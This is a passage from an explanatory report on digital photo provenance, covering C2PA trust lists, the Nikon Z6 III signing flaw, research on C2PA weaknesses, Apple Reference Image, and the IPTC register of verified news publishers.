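The coalition froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, it accepts no new certificates, but those already on it work until they expire, and files signed before then still count as valid under the old rules. Validators may consult both lists during the transition if they show users which one a signer belongs to. In early 2026 the coalition's public checking tool, Verify, still used only the interim list, so a product that had gone through only the new program would have appeared there as an unknown signer.

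The blogger Goedecke counted only 26 certificates on the official list, although each belongs to a CA that can serve many products. Whoever keeps the list has power over CAs similar to that of browser makers, which raises the same question of fairness. One of the three people who led the task force behind the program works for Google, whose phone was the first to earn the top rating. Companies therefore help write the tests for their own products and their competitors', though this is not evidence of favouritism.

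### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Owners who registered for the Nikon Authenticity Service could load a certificate onto their cameras. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken.

The weakness was in multiple exposure, a feature that combines several shots into one picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* describes how Horshack's camera signed a picture that consisted mostly of an image from his other Z6 III, which had no certificate. Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service. Later that month Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug in an airliner's cockpit.

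Online checking tools accepted the pug image because the signature was genuine, the certificate belonged to Horshack's camera, and the file had not changed since the camera signed it. The statement the camera had signed was nevertheless false. Horshack did not need to extract the private key, just as DigiNotar's intruder did not need to copy the keys in the security module, because both could make a device sign what they chose.

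PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that the suspension achieved little by itself. It stopped new certificates, but cameras that already had one could go on signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service, which then removed the certificate. An owner who meant to cheat could therefore keep signing by not connecting the camera. Nikon also switched off its online verification for all its cameras, according to heise online's *Photo news*, but other companies' validators still accepted the forgeries.

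Later in September, Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued before the suspension and that their photos "cannot be used as proof of provenance." As with DigiNotar, this also affected people who had done nothing wrong, because the signatures could not be used to tell genuine photos from forged ones.

Even after this, the forgeries could still pass, because the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates unless the user told them to. When Horshack turned the check on, his forgeries failed. He asked the developers of one widely available tool to turn it on by default. Heise online thought the practical damage was probably small, since few people used the system yet, and suggested that the member companies test one another's firmware for such gaps before release.

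A camera with no such flaw can still sign a misleading picture if someone photographs a screen. Heise online argues that the record also covers who took the photo, where and when, so a picture of the US president that a stranger photographed from a monitor in a small town would convince few people. A picture by a well-known agency photographer in front of the White House is credible partly because of the photographer's name. This is a good argument for checking the source, but not for relying on the device certificate alone, which doesn't name the photographer.

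### Five security goals

The Nikon case concerned one product. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, examined the standard as a whole. Most of the team are at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, one member works for the US National Security Agency, and Krawetz runs a photo forensics service. They looked at the specification, the conformance program and several public validators. They list five goals that a provenance system should meet, of which the coalition claims only two:

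| Goal | What it requires | Claimed by the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect tampering with the record | Yes |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range | Yes |
| Timestamp agreement | The signing device and the validator agree on the timestamp | No |
| Validator consistency | Validators with the same version and trust lists reach the same verdict | No |
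| Strong file integrity | Validators detect any change to the file, including its other metadata | No |

They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five goals. The main reason, sufficient on its own, is that validators do not have to check for revoked certificates. Someone with a stolen key can alter a picture, write a new record and sign it, and a validator that skips the check will accept the result.

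Two months earlier, the same researchers had judged the standard a little less harshly. In a lecture announcement, UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Talk* (2026), they credited it with meeting its limited goal of making tampering with assertions evident. The two judgements are consistent if the harsher one takes stolen keys into account and the milder one does not. C2PA still exposes the simplest kind of tampering, in which a forger without a usable key changes a signed assertion.

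The coalition made the online check optional to protect privacy, because a query to the CA can reveal what somebody is looking at. The DigiNotar investigation shows that this concern is real, since Fox-IT used such queries to count the IP addresses of people whose connections the attacker had intercepted. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer validators to download a full list of revoked certificates, so that nobody learns which certificate the reader is checking. C2PA rules this out because the lists can be large and slow to fetch.

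C2PA encourages signing software to ask the CA for its certificate's status just before signing and to store the answer in the record. With a trusted timestamp, a stored answer of "good" lets a validator accept the signature without another query. This works if someone steals the key later, because pictures signed before the theft remain trustworthy. It would not have worked for the Z6 III, because the flaw was there from the first day. A CA queried in August 2025 would have answered "good" because nobody had yet reported a problem. Only a new query could reveal the later revocation, and the specification makes that query optional for the validator.

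#### Timestamps

The team used formal methods to study timestamps. They modelled the messages between the signer, time-stamping authority and validator, and analysed what an attacker could do by intercepting and replacing messages without breaking the cryptography. The models showed that the signer and validator agree on the assertions but not necessarily on the timestamp.

Suppose the Courier signs a photo on Monday and gets a timestamp for the signature. Nothing the Courier signed refers to the timestamp, so on Thursday somebody else can delete it, send the same signature to a time-stamping authority and attach the new timestamp. The authority correctly attests that the signature existed on Thursday, and the validator displays Thursday's date without any warning. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so this method can make a photo look newer but not older. Someone could use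 it to present last year's riot as today's. Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting signed evidence of the time among the assertions, where nobody could swap it.

#### Validators that disagree

The team tested several widely used validators and found that the same image could pass in one and fail in another. One example was Horshack's signed AI image. Adobe's Inspect tool reported its signature as valid, and another conforming validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

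Golaszewski and colleagues date that revocation to November 2025, but PetaPixel reported that Horshack's forgeries failed a revocation check in September. September is more likely, because the paper, dated 23 April 2026, describes a validator accepting the image more than six months after the revocation, and November was less than six months earlier.

The C2PA specification makes disagreement between validators likely. A validator needs to support only one version of the standard and may ignore any part of a record that it does not recognise. For a while, two trust lists were also in use. A reader who gets "valid" from one tool and "invalid" from another must decide which toolmaker to believe, and so must again judge a source.

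#### Data outside the signature

Google's Pixel 10 Pro used an exclusion range to leave the GPS location out of the protected part of the file. The researchers changed the location in one of its photos, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without reporting a problem. Under the coalition's rules this was not a forged assertion, because a signer is responsible only for assertions that it lists as its own, and the location was ordinary metadata outside the record. But few users would know that distinction when a checking tool shows them the location on a map.

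#### Records that expire

The office of Arizona's Secretary of State, which runs the state's elections, piloted C2PA. An image from the pilot passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues partly blame expired certificates, and expiry without a usable timestamp would explain the result under the coalition's rules. Yet the coalition advertises records that remain valid indefinitely. US law requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months, so a signature that fails after 12 months is of little use as evidence.

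Old records would also be at risk if someone learned to compute private keys from public ones. Version 2.3 permits signatures on the P-256 curve, which Chrome plans to stop accepting for CA keys, and it permits no post-quantum algorithms. Each record includes the signer's certificate, which contains the public key. A forger who computed an old camera's private key from it could sign fake photos that appear to be old. A timestamp from before such an attack became possible would help identify genuine photos, provided the time-stamping authority's own key was safe.

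#### Fixes so far

The conformance program might have caught some of these faults, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that it certifies products without a technical review. It relies largely on makers' own reports and sets no security requirements for validators. Its certificates are therefore weaker evidence of reliability than the Content Authenticity Initiative suggests when it compares the program to Wi-Fi and Bluetooth testing.

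The coalition and Google have acted on some of the researchers' suggestions. For example, the researchers had complained that records did not include the version of the standard they followed. Version 2.3 added a field for this, but the field is optional and validators may ignore it. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That advice seems right for any decision that rests on the signature alone. An editor who also knows the photographer is less exposed to these faults, because a forgery would have to pass the validator and also deceive the editor.

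### Which combinations give high confidence

Microsoft, which helped found the coalition, has also acknowledged weaknesses. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) compared signed records, invisible watermarks and fingerprints, and asked when a checker could be certain about a file's origin and changes. They call this high-confidence validation and describe two ways to achieve it. In the first, the file still carries a valid C2PA record signed in a secure setting. In the second, the record is missing, but an invisible watermark contains an identification number that leads to a stored copy.

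Signed records and watermarks complement each other. A record can hold a detailed history, but anyone can strip it from a file. A watermark is harder to remove but can hold little more than a number. Fingerprints do not qualify, because they match pictures by similarity and take a lot of resources to use on a large scale. Young and colleagues would reserve them for investigators who can assess possible matches by hand.

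They also conclude that an ordinary camera without an internet connection cannot provide high confidence, because its owner has physical access and plenty of time to tamper with it. Their remedy is a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that holds the keys and signs separately from the rest of the system. The coalition's two security levels are a step towards this, because certificates can now reflect how well a product protects its signing.

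Even the top rating does not guarantee that an image is authentic. In August 2026, Buchanan published an AI-generated image with a valid credential from Google's Pixel camera app, which holds that rating (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, 2026).

Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools show only high-confidence results, or at least clearly mark the others. They worry about "reversal attacks", which make genuine material look synthetic or synthetic material look genuine. For example, a politician's aide could try to discredit a real photo of a bribe by altering a patch of wallpaper with an AI tool and letting the tool sign a truthful record of the edit. If a site displayed only "edited with AI", many people would dismiss the whole picture. The report suggests showing where in the image the edit took place and, if possible, a small copy of the original.

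Showing only high-confidence results may lead people to treat a missing label as a sign of fakery, even though most genuine photos come from devices that cannot meet the standard. Young and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose more research on display and public education. Much would still depend on viewers, who, as the Nikon case showed, can get a confident answer from a tool with its revocation check switched off.

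### When the record and the watermark disagree

Records and watermarks can also contradict each other, because software usually checks them separately. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) made 500 images with the AI generator Stable Diffusion XL and added an invisible watermark that marked them as synthetic. They signed some copies with an accurate record that named the generator and gave others a record that mentioned only editing in a photo program.

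The misleading record passed the cryptographic check. Someone who looked only at the record would have taken the image for an ordinary edited picture, although a watermark check would have identified it as AI-generated. No one had to steal a key, because a signature protects what the signer chose to include and C2PA does not require signers to disclose AI generation.

Their remedy is to read both signals and flag any file whose record doesn't mention AI but whose pixels carry an AI watermark. This check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that the team had compressed, cropped or degraded to imitate a screenshot before signing. The size of the watermark partly explains this accuracy. It contained 256 bits, and the detector needed to recover at least 192 of them (75%). If an unmarked picture gives random bits, the expected number of matches is 128 with a standard deviation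 of 8, so 192 is eight standard deviations above chance and false alarms should be extremely rare.

The perfect score is weaker evidence about real forgers. The team signed its images with a certificate it had made itself, so a validator that checked the official trust list would have found the records valid but not trusted. To produce a trusted record, a forger would need a listed product that signs an AI image without disclosing its origin, as Horshack's camera did. The joint check might have exposed a picture like the pug if the image generator had left a watermark that survived.

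Many AI image generators leave no watermark. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% had adequate watermarking, and they note that others have proved that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks. If a forger removes the watermark, it can no longer contradict the signed record. Checking the signed record against the watermark therefore works best against people who launder AI images carelessly or do not know that the watermark is there.

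## Apple Reference Image

In September 2026 Apple released Apple Reference Image, a camera feature meant to make a photo believable no matter who took it. An unknown bystander could photograph a police beating, post the picture anonymously, and still have evidence that a real camera recorded it. If that works, readers have less need to ask who published a photo, which makes the feature the strongest current rival to vouching for sources.

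Apple (2026) announced Apple Reference Image on 9 September with the iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max. It works only with the main camera of those two models, and owners have to turn it on. Apple compares the result to a film negative. According to Factree's *Apple Reference Image* (2026), photographers accused of retouching could once hold the negative up to the light.

C2PA cameras generally sign a picture after the camera's software has processed it. In its design paper of 15 September, Apple (2026) argues that this lets an attacker feed false pixels into the connection between the sensor and the rest of the phone, or take over the operating system and change the picture before the phone signs it. The sensor could sign its raw readings instead, but nobody can view those as a picture until software has processed them. Each point on the sensor measures only one colour, so software has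 to estimate the other two from neighbouring points, and it must also correct for the lens. In Apple's design, the sensor therefore signs the raw readings at once, and Apple's servers turn them into a picture later.

### Taking the picture

Sam Gregory works for WITNESS, a human rights group that began building tools for trustworthy photos about fifteen years ago. Apple briefed him before the launch. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) explains that each sensor generates its own pair of keys on the factory line and never releases the private one. Apple certifies only the public key.

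When the photographer switches to Reference mode, the sensor restarts with its firmware unable to change the pixels. The sensor signs the pixels as it captures them, before the operating system receives anything. This should rule out the multiple-exposure trick that worked on Nikon's Z6 III. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in the phone, signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the zoom and focal length, and these cannot alter the pixels.

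An iPhone collects a signed time token from Apple every 15 minutes on average, and the sensor signs the latest token together with the pixels. This token sets the earliest possible time for the photo, much as the newspaper did in Mitch McConnell's July picture, because nobody could have photographed that day's sports page before the Washington Post published it. After the shot, the phone requests a second token, which sets the latest possible time. If the tokens date from 14:00 and 14:10, the photographer took the picture between those times.

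This also works without a network, but less precisely. Suppose a phone loses its connection on Monday, takes a photo on Thursday and reconnects on Friday. The viewer learns only that the photo was taken between Monday and Friday. A forger can widen this window by staying offline but can't move it to exclude the true time. That is an improvement on C2PA's timestamps, which can be replaced.

### Developing it

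The signed readings stay on the phone as a "digital negative" until the owner chooses to develop them. The phone then sends the negative to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple built to process personal data so that no one, including Apple, can see it. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers check both signatures and confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone and that approved software handled the image.

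The servers also run an AI model that scores whether the readings have the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors. If the image passes, the servers apply the minimum processing, produce a JPEG, and have Apple's signing service sign it. The signature combines RSA-3072, a long-established algorithm, with the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA-87, so a forger would have to break both.

The owner gets two pictures, an ordinary photo to edit freely and a reference image that nobody can edit without breaking the signature. If the owner uses an AI tool to remove a passer-by from the ordinary photo, the passer-by still appears in the reference image, and a viewer can switch between the two. The phone moves the negative to its deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner restores it. Once it is erased, nobody can develop it again to check Apple's work.

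### Anonymity and revocation

The finished image carries Apple's signature, which is the same on every reference image, but no certificate for the particular phone, so an outsider who has two reference images cannot tell whether one phone took both. In *Apple's Verified Photography System*, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote that the system can show when several images came from the same iPhone, but a reader of his blog pointed out that Apple promises it cannot.

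Apple presents this as an advantage over rival systems, which it says make photographers in conflict zones choose between anonymity and proof. The criticism is fair to a camera like the Z6 III, which signed with its own certificate, but less fair to C2PA as a whole, since the current standard's trust list covers products, not people. Google's Pixel 10 also signs each photo with a new certificate so that outsiders cannot link one photo to another.

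The photo becomes anonymous only when its owner develops it. Another of Schneier's readers quoted Apple's guidance, which warns that an undeveloped Reference mode photo may contain the phone's serial number and the full frame, even if the photographer zoomed in. Someone who photographs soldiers from a doorway, zooms in past the door frame and shares the file before developing it could reveal the phone's serial number and the hiding place.

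Apple's revocation service also keeps a record of which sensor produced which photo. The service never receives the image, and the public cannot search the record. But a government that could compel Apple to look up a published photo's identifier might learn which sensor took the photo. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers on Hacker News and Reddit similarly objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

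Apple needs this record to revoke images. It can withdraw one photo or every photo from one sensor, including those taken before anyone noticed a problem. Each viewer's device downloads the list of revoked images and checks it locally, so Apple does not learn which images people view. This is close to what Golaszewski and colleagues recommended for C2PA, and it is easier for Apple, which has only one list to distribute.

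Unlike Nikon, which had to invalidate every certificate, Apple could single out one tampered phone. That advantage would shrink if all the sensors shared a design flaw, because Apple would then have to find the forgeries one by one or revoke everything.

The AI model could also make mistakes. If a series of photos from one camera drifts too far from the model's predictions, Apple can revoke all of that sensor's reference images. If ten million people used the feature and the model wrongly flagged one sensor in 100,000, a hundred honest photographers would lose all their reference images. Apple keeps the model's workings secret. Gregory considers this defensible because forgers would study a public version, but the secrecy also makes it hard for a photographer to dispute a revocation.

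### Screens, staged scenes and captions

Apple guarantees that a reference image is "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor in an iPhone camera" within a known period. A forger could meet these conditions by generating a picture of a riot, displaying it on a good monitor, and photographing it in Reference mode so that it fills the frame. The sensor did capture that light, the time bounds are correct, and Apple's servers process the readings faithfully. Apple then signs the photograph, which shows a monitor but looks to a viewer like a riot.

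Developers raised this objection soon after the launch. The check on the sensor's physical characteristics may not help, because a photograph of a screen still comes from a genuine Apple sensor. Such photographs often contain other clues, such as reflections in the glass or the wavy bands that can appear when the screen's pixel grid interferes with the sensor's grid. Gregory writes that specialist camera apps have looked for rephotographed screens for some time, but that Apple's paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis does so. Even if it does, the result would be another probability, open to error like those of the detectors in the first section. A careful forger could also adjust the distance and focus, or use a large print instead of a screen.

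Heise online's test for photographed screens is to ask who took the picture and where. That doesn't work here, because Apple leaves out the photographer's name and Gregory reports that the system does not rely on location. Anonymity makes the feature useful to a witness in danger, but it also removes much of the context that would expose a photographed screen. The timestamps would add to the deception because they record when the screen was photographed, so a real picture from 2023 photographed from a screen in 2026 would carry a signed 2026 date.

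Revocation might discourage this, but Apple would first have to decide that such a picture was fraudulent, even though its servers would have signed a true statement about the sensor. To revoke the image because of what it appears to show, someone would have to judge its content, and Apple designed the system so that the company never sees that content.

Staging is a simpler problem, because it takes place in front of the lens. A reference image of Eugène Appert's posed actors would have exposed his pasting by showing their own heads, but it would also have certified the posed atrocity as a faithful record of what the camera saw. If he had photographed the finished montage, that image would have been certified too.

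The feature helps against misleading captions in one common case, when an old picture is presented as new. Someone who posts a photo of last year's flood as today's can't produce a reference image with today's date, except by photographing a screen. The signature doesn't help if the caption names the wrong town or blames the wrong army for a real explosion. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) made this caveat about staged and misleading pictures the day after the launch.

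If the phone had existed in July, McConnell's office could have used it to rebut Grok's claim that his picture was three years old. The evidence would have been far better than what the forensics experts had, but the doubts about his health would have remained.

Apple does not seem to have replied directly to the objection about screens, and it did not immediately respond when Gizmodo asked for comment at the launch. Its paper defines authenticity as a match between the image and the scene in front of the camera, so a photographed monitor counts as authentic. But Apple introduces the problem by discussing photographs meant to prove that something happened, which is a much larger claim than its signature can support.

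### Trusting the manufacturer

One of Schneier's readers summed up the design as Apple vouching for the image in place of photographers and institutions. The signature means the same thing even if the photographer is a stranger or a liar, but everyone has to trust Apple to certify only keys that are inside real sensors, to run the software it says it runs, and to sign nothing else.

Outsiders can check part of this. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's assurance that experts can examine the software that develops the pictures. Under the design Apple published for Private Cloud Compute in 2024, an iPhone sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public log, an arrangement much like Certificate Transparency. The accounting firm Ernst & Young has also examined Apple's controls over how it sets up these servers (Apple, 2026), but the examination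 covered May 2025 to April 2026, before anyone could use Reference Image.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the phone's side of the system and opened interfaces that Apple does not offer to the public, which let them send their own requests to the servers. Their work predates Reference Image and did not break it, but it shows why the servers should rely on the sensor's signature and never trust the phone's software, which is how Apple says the feature works.

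Other parts are harder to inspect. If someone at a factory got Apple's systems to certify a key held outside a real sensor, whoever held the key could sign invented readings, and the secret AI model would be the main defence. An intruder who could use Apple's signing service could sign a fake photo without a camera. Apple keeps its record of signed photos private for good reasons, but outsiders therefore can't search it for a forgery the way they can search the public logs for a false certificate.

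Apple has a lot to lose from a scandal, which counts in its favour, though the same was true of DigiNotar. Apple also has an interest in both authenticating photos and offering AI image tools. The announcement of Reference Image also promoted tools for extending and reframing photos and for generating photorealistic images. Apple plans to add SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to most edited images in a software update later in 2026.

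The company and its regulators also decide who can use the system. At launch Apple did not offer it in China, citing regulatory requirements, and people in the EU could develop and view reference images but not take them. A reader of Schneier's blog worried that somebody could compromise a journalist's phone, or claim to have done so, to invalidate all the evidence on it. Apple designed the sensor to resist tampering, so a false claim of tampering may be the greater danger. A government could press Apple to revoke the images without touching the phone.

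Another reader asked why Apple had not used C2PA, an open standard. C2PA could carry a signature like Apple's, and many more programs could then read it, whereas Apple announced viewing tools only for its own operating systems. A platform that shrinks a reference image would also break its signature, so the proof depends on other companies preserving the file. People who can't afford the phone may also suffer if audiences begin to expect such proof. *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, the title of an earlier WITNESS report on this kind of tool that Gregory helped write, is a fair description of that risk.

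By early October 2026, less than three weeks after the phones went on sale, no one had publicly reported a successful forgery, which is weak evidence of security. Adam Horshack found Nikon's flaw in about a week, but he needed only two cameras and a menu option, while an attack on Apple's sensor might require a laboratory. No newsroom is publicly known to rely on the feature.

A newsroom would also need proof of who took and published a picture, which Reference Image deliberately omits. The omission suits a whistleblower, who wants proof that names nobody, but photographers who sell pictures want proof that they took them, and newspapers want readers to know that they published them. Anyone can copy a reference image and post it under another name with Apple's signature intact.

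## The register of verified news publishers

News publishers want a signature that names them and stays with a picture when other people copy it, features that Apple left out. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, keeps a register of publishers' certificates for this purpose, called the Verified News Publishers List. A validator that checks the list can show a reader that the BBC, for example, signed a video. IPTC (2024) announced the first phase on 13 September 2024 with three members: the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcaster WDR.

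### Getting onto the list

The IPTC checks that an applicant is the news organisation it claims to be and issues a credential. A commercial certificate authority makes its own checks and issues a certificate, which the IPTC then adds to the list. The publisher can get the credential and the certificate in either order.

Members of the IPTC or the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, can apply for a credential by emailing the IPTC a form from an address it already knows to be a member's. For any other publisher, an officer must prove that they work there and that they sit on its top governing body or have that body's authorisation. Under the IPTC's credential policy, last updated in December 2024, the credential lasts one year. In the first phase, the credential could be as simple as an email from the IPTC's managing director.

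The IPTC's certificate policy of 2 November 2026 lists five accepted certificate authorities: DigiCert, D-Trust, GlobalSign, SSL.com and Trufo. Each must confirm that the organisation is registered and that the person requesting the certificate acts on its behalf. Each must also run a service for checking whether a certificate has been revoked, and require customers to report any mishandling of their private keys, which then triggers revocation. According to IPTC (2026), a certificate costs between hundreds and a few thousand dollars or euros a year.

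The policy also excludes certificates that a vendor uses to sign for several organisations. Suppose a software company signs everything for the Courier and forty other websites with one certificate. If the IPTC listed that certificate after checking only the Courier, all forty-one sites would appear to be verified news publishers.

The Courier's credential has to be valid when the IPTC adds the certificate, but the certificate stays on the list after it expires, so people can still check old photos. Being on the list therefore means the IPTC checked a publisher at some point, perhaps years ago.

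### Two signatures on one picture

When the IPTC started the list, publishers signed C2PA records themselves. The coalition's official trust list now covers products, so a record signed by the Courier's software names the software. A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), has specified a second signature, the identity assertion, that lets an organisation sign content in its own name. This signature requires a second certificate, which is the kind the IPTC now lists. CAWG has made the IPTC's list one of the standard lists that every compliant validator must support.

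In July 2026 the IPTC knew of only one commercial product with built-in support for the approach it recommends. That product came from Trufo, one of the CAs the IPTC accepts.

The IPTC advises publishers to delete all existing C2PA data from a picture just before publication and add a new record with only the details they are willing to attest. It calls this "clean slate stamping". A camera's record can include a time and place that would endanger a source, and few tools can yet remove such details one by one. But readers can then no longer check the camera's signature and have to rely on the publisher to have checked it, so institutional vouching replaces part of the content authentication.

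The IPTC quotes Paul Reinitz, a consultant formerly at Getty Images, who argues that complete anonymity and verified authenticity are incompatible. He proposes that photographers prove their identity to a newsroom, which then publicly signs the picture. Apple's reference images are a partial counterexample, since they authenticate a picture without naming the photographer.

### Identity without editorial judgement

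The IPTC's central rule is that it verifies publishers' identities and makes no claim about whether what they publish is true or trustworthy. It will have a certificate revoked if someone has compromised the private key, but not for editorial reasons, so a listed outlet that invented a massacre would stay on the list. Its credential policy gives other examples of grounds for revocation, such as false details in the application or a request from the publisher, but none concerns the accuracy of the journalism.

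There are good reasons not to apply an editorial test to publishers on the register. The IPTC's members are news organisations and their suppliers, so such a test would have them judging their competitors. It would also give governments an obvious way to press for a hostile outlet's removal. A signature is useful even when the publisher is dishonest, because researchers can use it to trace a false report to a state propaganda channel. Revocation is also a poor punishment, because it can cast doubt on every accurate picture signed with the same certificate.

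Other organisations can judge quality. For example, more than 2,600 outlets in 135 countries use the Journalism Trust Initiative's standard for journalistic practice. The IPTC has published guidelines on how outlets can attach such signals of quality to their content.

The case against the rule is that readers may not understand it. Few people who see the words "Verified News Publisher" will look up the policy, and even the IPTC's site, *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme*, refers to "trusted news organisations". Kaptur (2026), a trade publication on visual technology, describes a study of about 2,000 news consumers in which provenance information raised trust in both the image and its source, most of all for the outlets they had trusted least. Some of those outlets may have deserved more trust, but a dishonest outlet would presumably benefit too, without improving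 its reporting.

The rule is also less neutral than it sounds, because the IPTC has to decide which applicants count as news publishers. Its credential policy gives priority to some applicants, such as those whose identity is easy to check. The IPTC has much more discretion over whom to admit than over whom to remove. It could quietly leave a propaganda outlet's application pending, but it could not remove the Courier if a new owner bought the company, kept its name and used it to publish propaganda.

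The rule seems right for a register of identities, but the name is misleading because the list raises q without changing r, the chance that the source is right. A label such as "publisher's identity confirmed" would be clearer.

### Signing a file and signing a feed

A signature on a file covers only that file. If the Courier signs fifty photos of a demonstration and later withdraws three that embarrass the mayor, the signatures on the other forty-seven remain valid, and nothing in those files shows that there used to be more.

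A signed feed can reveal this. In the simplest design, the Courier hashes its first entry, hashes the result together with the second entry, and so on:

h(n) = hash(h(n − 1), entry n)

The Courier signs each new hash. The fiftieth hash depends on all fifty entries, so a reader who saved it can later request the entries and repeat the calculation. If the Courier has removed, altered or inserted anything among them, the new hash will differ from the saved one. Certificate Transparency logs offer the same assurance with a hash tree.

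The social network Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, which signs whole accounts in a similar way. *Authenticated Transfer* (Holmgren and Newbold, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes how it works. Each account has a repository of its posts and other records, and the software arranges the hashes of all the records in a tree. The account's key then signs a commit, a short statement containing the tree's root, the account's identifier and a revision number that must increase with every change. To check a post, software follows the hashes up to the root, looks up the account's current public key and checks the signature. Images are stored elsewhere, but the post includes their hashes, so nobody can swap a picture unnoticed.

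A commit covers only the records that exist now. Earlier versions of the system worked more like the chain above, with each commit pointing to the one before. Bluesky removed this history in August 2023 because, according to its *Updates to Repository Sync Semantics* (2023), honouring a user's deletion meant erasing the post from the history too, and keeping the history made repositories five to ten times larger. Someone who downloads the Courier's repository today therefore sees no trace of a post that the Courier deleted yesterday.

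Services that follow an account continuously can still detect deletions, using the method in AT Protocol's *Sync*. Each change arrives with a list of the posts that the account created, edited or deleted. The receiving service undoes those changes on the new tree, which should give the root it stored last time. If the Courier deleted a post and left the deletion off the list, the roots would not match. Each update also refers to an earlier revision, so the service can tell when an update is missing. But most services receive updates through relays, which collect them from many servers, and a relay that dropped everything from the Courier might go unnoticed.

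It was reasonable for Bluesky to give up the history, since people should be able to delete their posts. Under the AT Protocol, sites that copy its data should carry out deletions within minutes and avoid publishing permanent snapshots. A newspaper has a weaker claim to delete things silently, although it may have to do so to protect a source or obey a court. As a compromise, a publisher's feed could keep the hashes of withdrawn items but delete their contents, so that readers could see that something had been removed but not what it was.

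### A stolen key

Feeds and files also differ in how well they recover from key compromise. Suppose the Courier signs 20 photos a day. A thief copies its private key at the end of day 10, and the Courier finds out at the end of day 40, when the CA revokes the certificate. By then the Courier has signed 800 genuine photos, 200 before the theft and 600 after it, and the thief has signed six fakes. All 806 signatures are mathematically valid.

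A timestamp dates a signature, and revocation withdraws the CA's backing, usually from a stated date. Neither shows who was using the key, so what readers can trust depends on when the theft took place:

| Timestamp on the photo | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| Days 1 to 10 | Genuine, because the thief did not yet have the key |
| Days 11 to 40 | Either the Courier or the thief may have signed it |
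| After day 40 | Not to be trusted on the signature alone |
| None | Undatable, so the thief may have signed it |

The revocation date affects which photos a validator accepts. If the CA gives day 40, a validator that accepts earlier signatures will accept all six fakes. If it gives day 10, the validator will reject the fakes along with 600 genuine photos. Investigators also have to work out when the theft happened, which may be difficult if the thief tampered with the logs, as DigiNotar's intruder did. If they could say only that it happened after day 3, 60 photos would be certainly safe instead of 200.

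Photos without timestamps are the hardest to trust, because the thief can put any date on a fake. The IPTC's July guidance describes secure timestamps as a requirement in recent versions of C2PA, but version 2.3 only recommends them. Because C2PA timestamps can be replaced, someone could also cast doubt on a genuine photo from day 5 by restamping it on day 20, but the thief could not give a fake a timestamp from day 5.

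To separate the 600 from the six, the Courier needs its own record of what it published, kept where the thief could not alter it. A signed feed can provide one, because other people hold copies. If the thief adds a fake to the feed, the Courier can spot the entry and discover the theft that day, much as a website owner can with Certificate Transparency. If the thief signs a separate file instead, its absence from the feed is suspicious, but only to readers who know that the Courier puts all its photos there.

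The AT Protocol also makes recovery easier. When an account changes its key, it must sign a new commit even if no post has changed. The Courier could delete the fakes, change the key and cover all its remaining posts with one new signature. It can't do the same for photos on other people's phones, which still carry the old signature. But a commit does not include the public key, so anyone checking an old commit also needs to know which key was current when it was signed.

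When the IPTC learns that somebody else is using a publisher's key, it tries to give the publisher up to 30 days to fix the problem before asking the CA to revoke the certificate. In the example, the full 30 days would give the thief until day 70. The policy allows immediate action in safety-critical cases, and the Courier can avoid the delay by going straight to its CA.

Even then, the revoked certificate normally stays on the IPTC's list. The IPTC warns that validators should not trust a certificate just because it is listed. But as the Nikon case showed, some validators do not check for revocation, and these might keep showing the thief's fakes as the Courier's work.

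### Publishers that sign

The IPTC's page for the list names the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, WDR, Deutsche Welle and the news agency Agence France-Presse, but gives no total. France Télévisions is also on the list. These six publishers, five of them public broadcasters, come from Britain, Canada, Germany and France. The list may include others, but it is probably tiny compared with the industry. The IPTC's Metawatch project, which checks whether publishers keep credits and captions in their photos, covers more than 500 publishers in 122 countries.

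France Télévisions became the first news provider to sign its daily output routinely, according to the IPTC. Rat (2025), in *France Télévisions leads the way with operational adoption of C2PA*, presents this as part of the broadcaster's public service mission. France Télévisions posts its signed 1 p.m. and 8 p.m. news programmes on a special page of its franceinfo.fr site. Each programme is a single video file, so the signature does not cover a clip that somebody cuts out with ordinary software and posts on a social network. The site's web certificate already identifies the source for viewers who watch on franceinfo.fr, so the signature is most useful when someone passes on the whole file.

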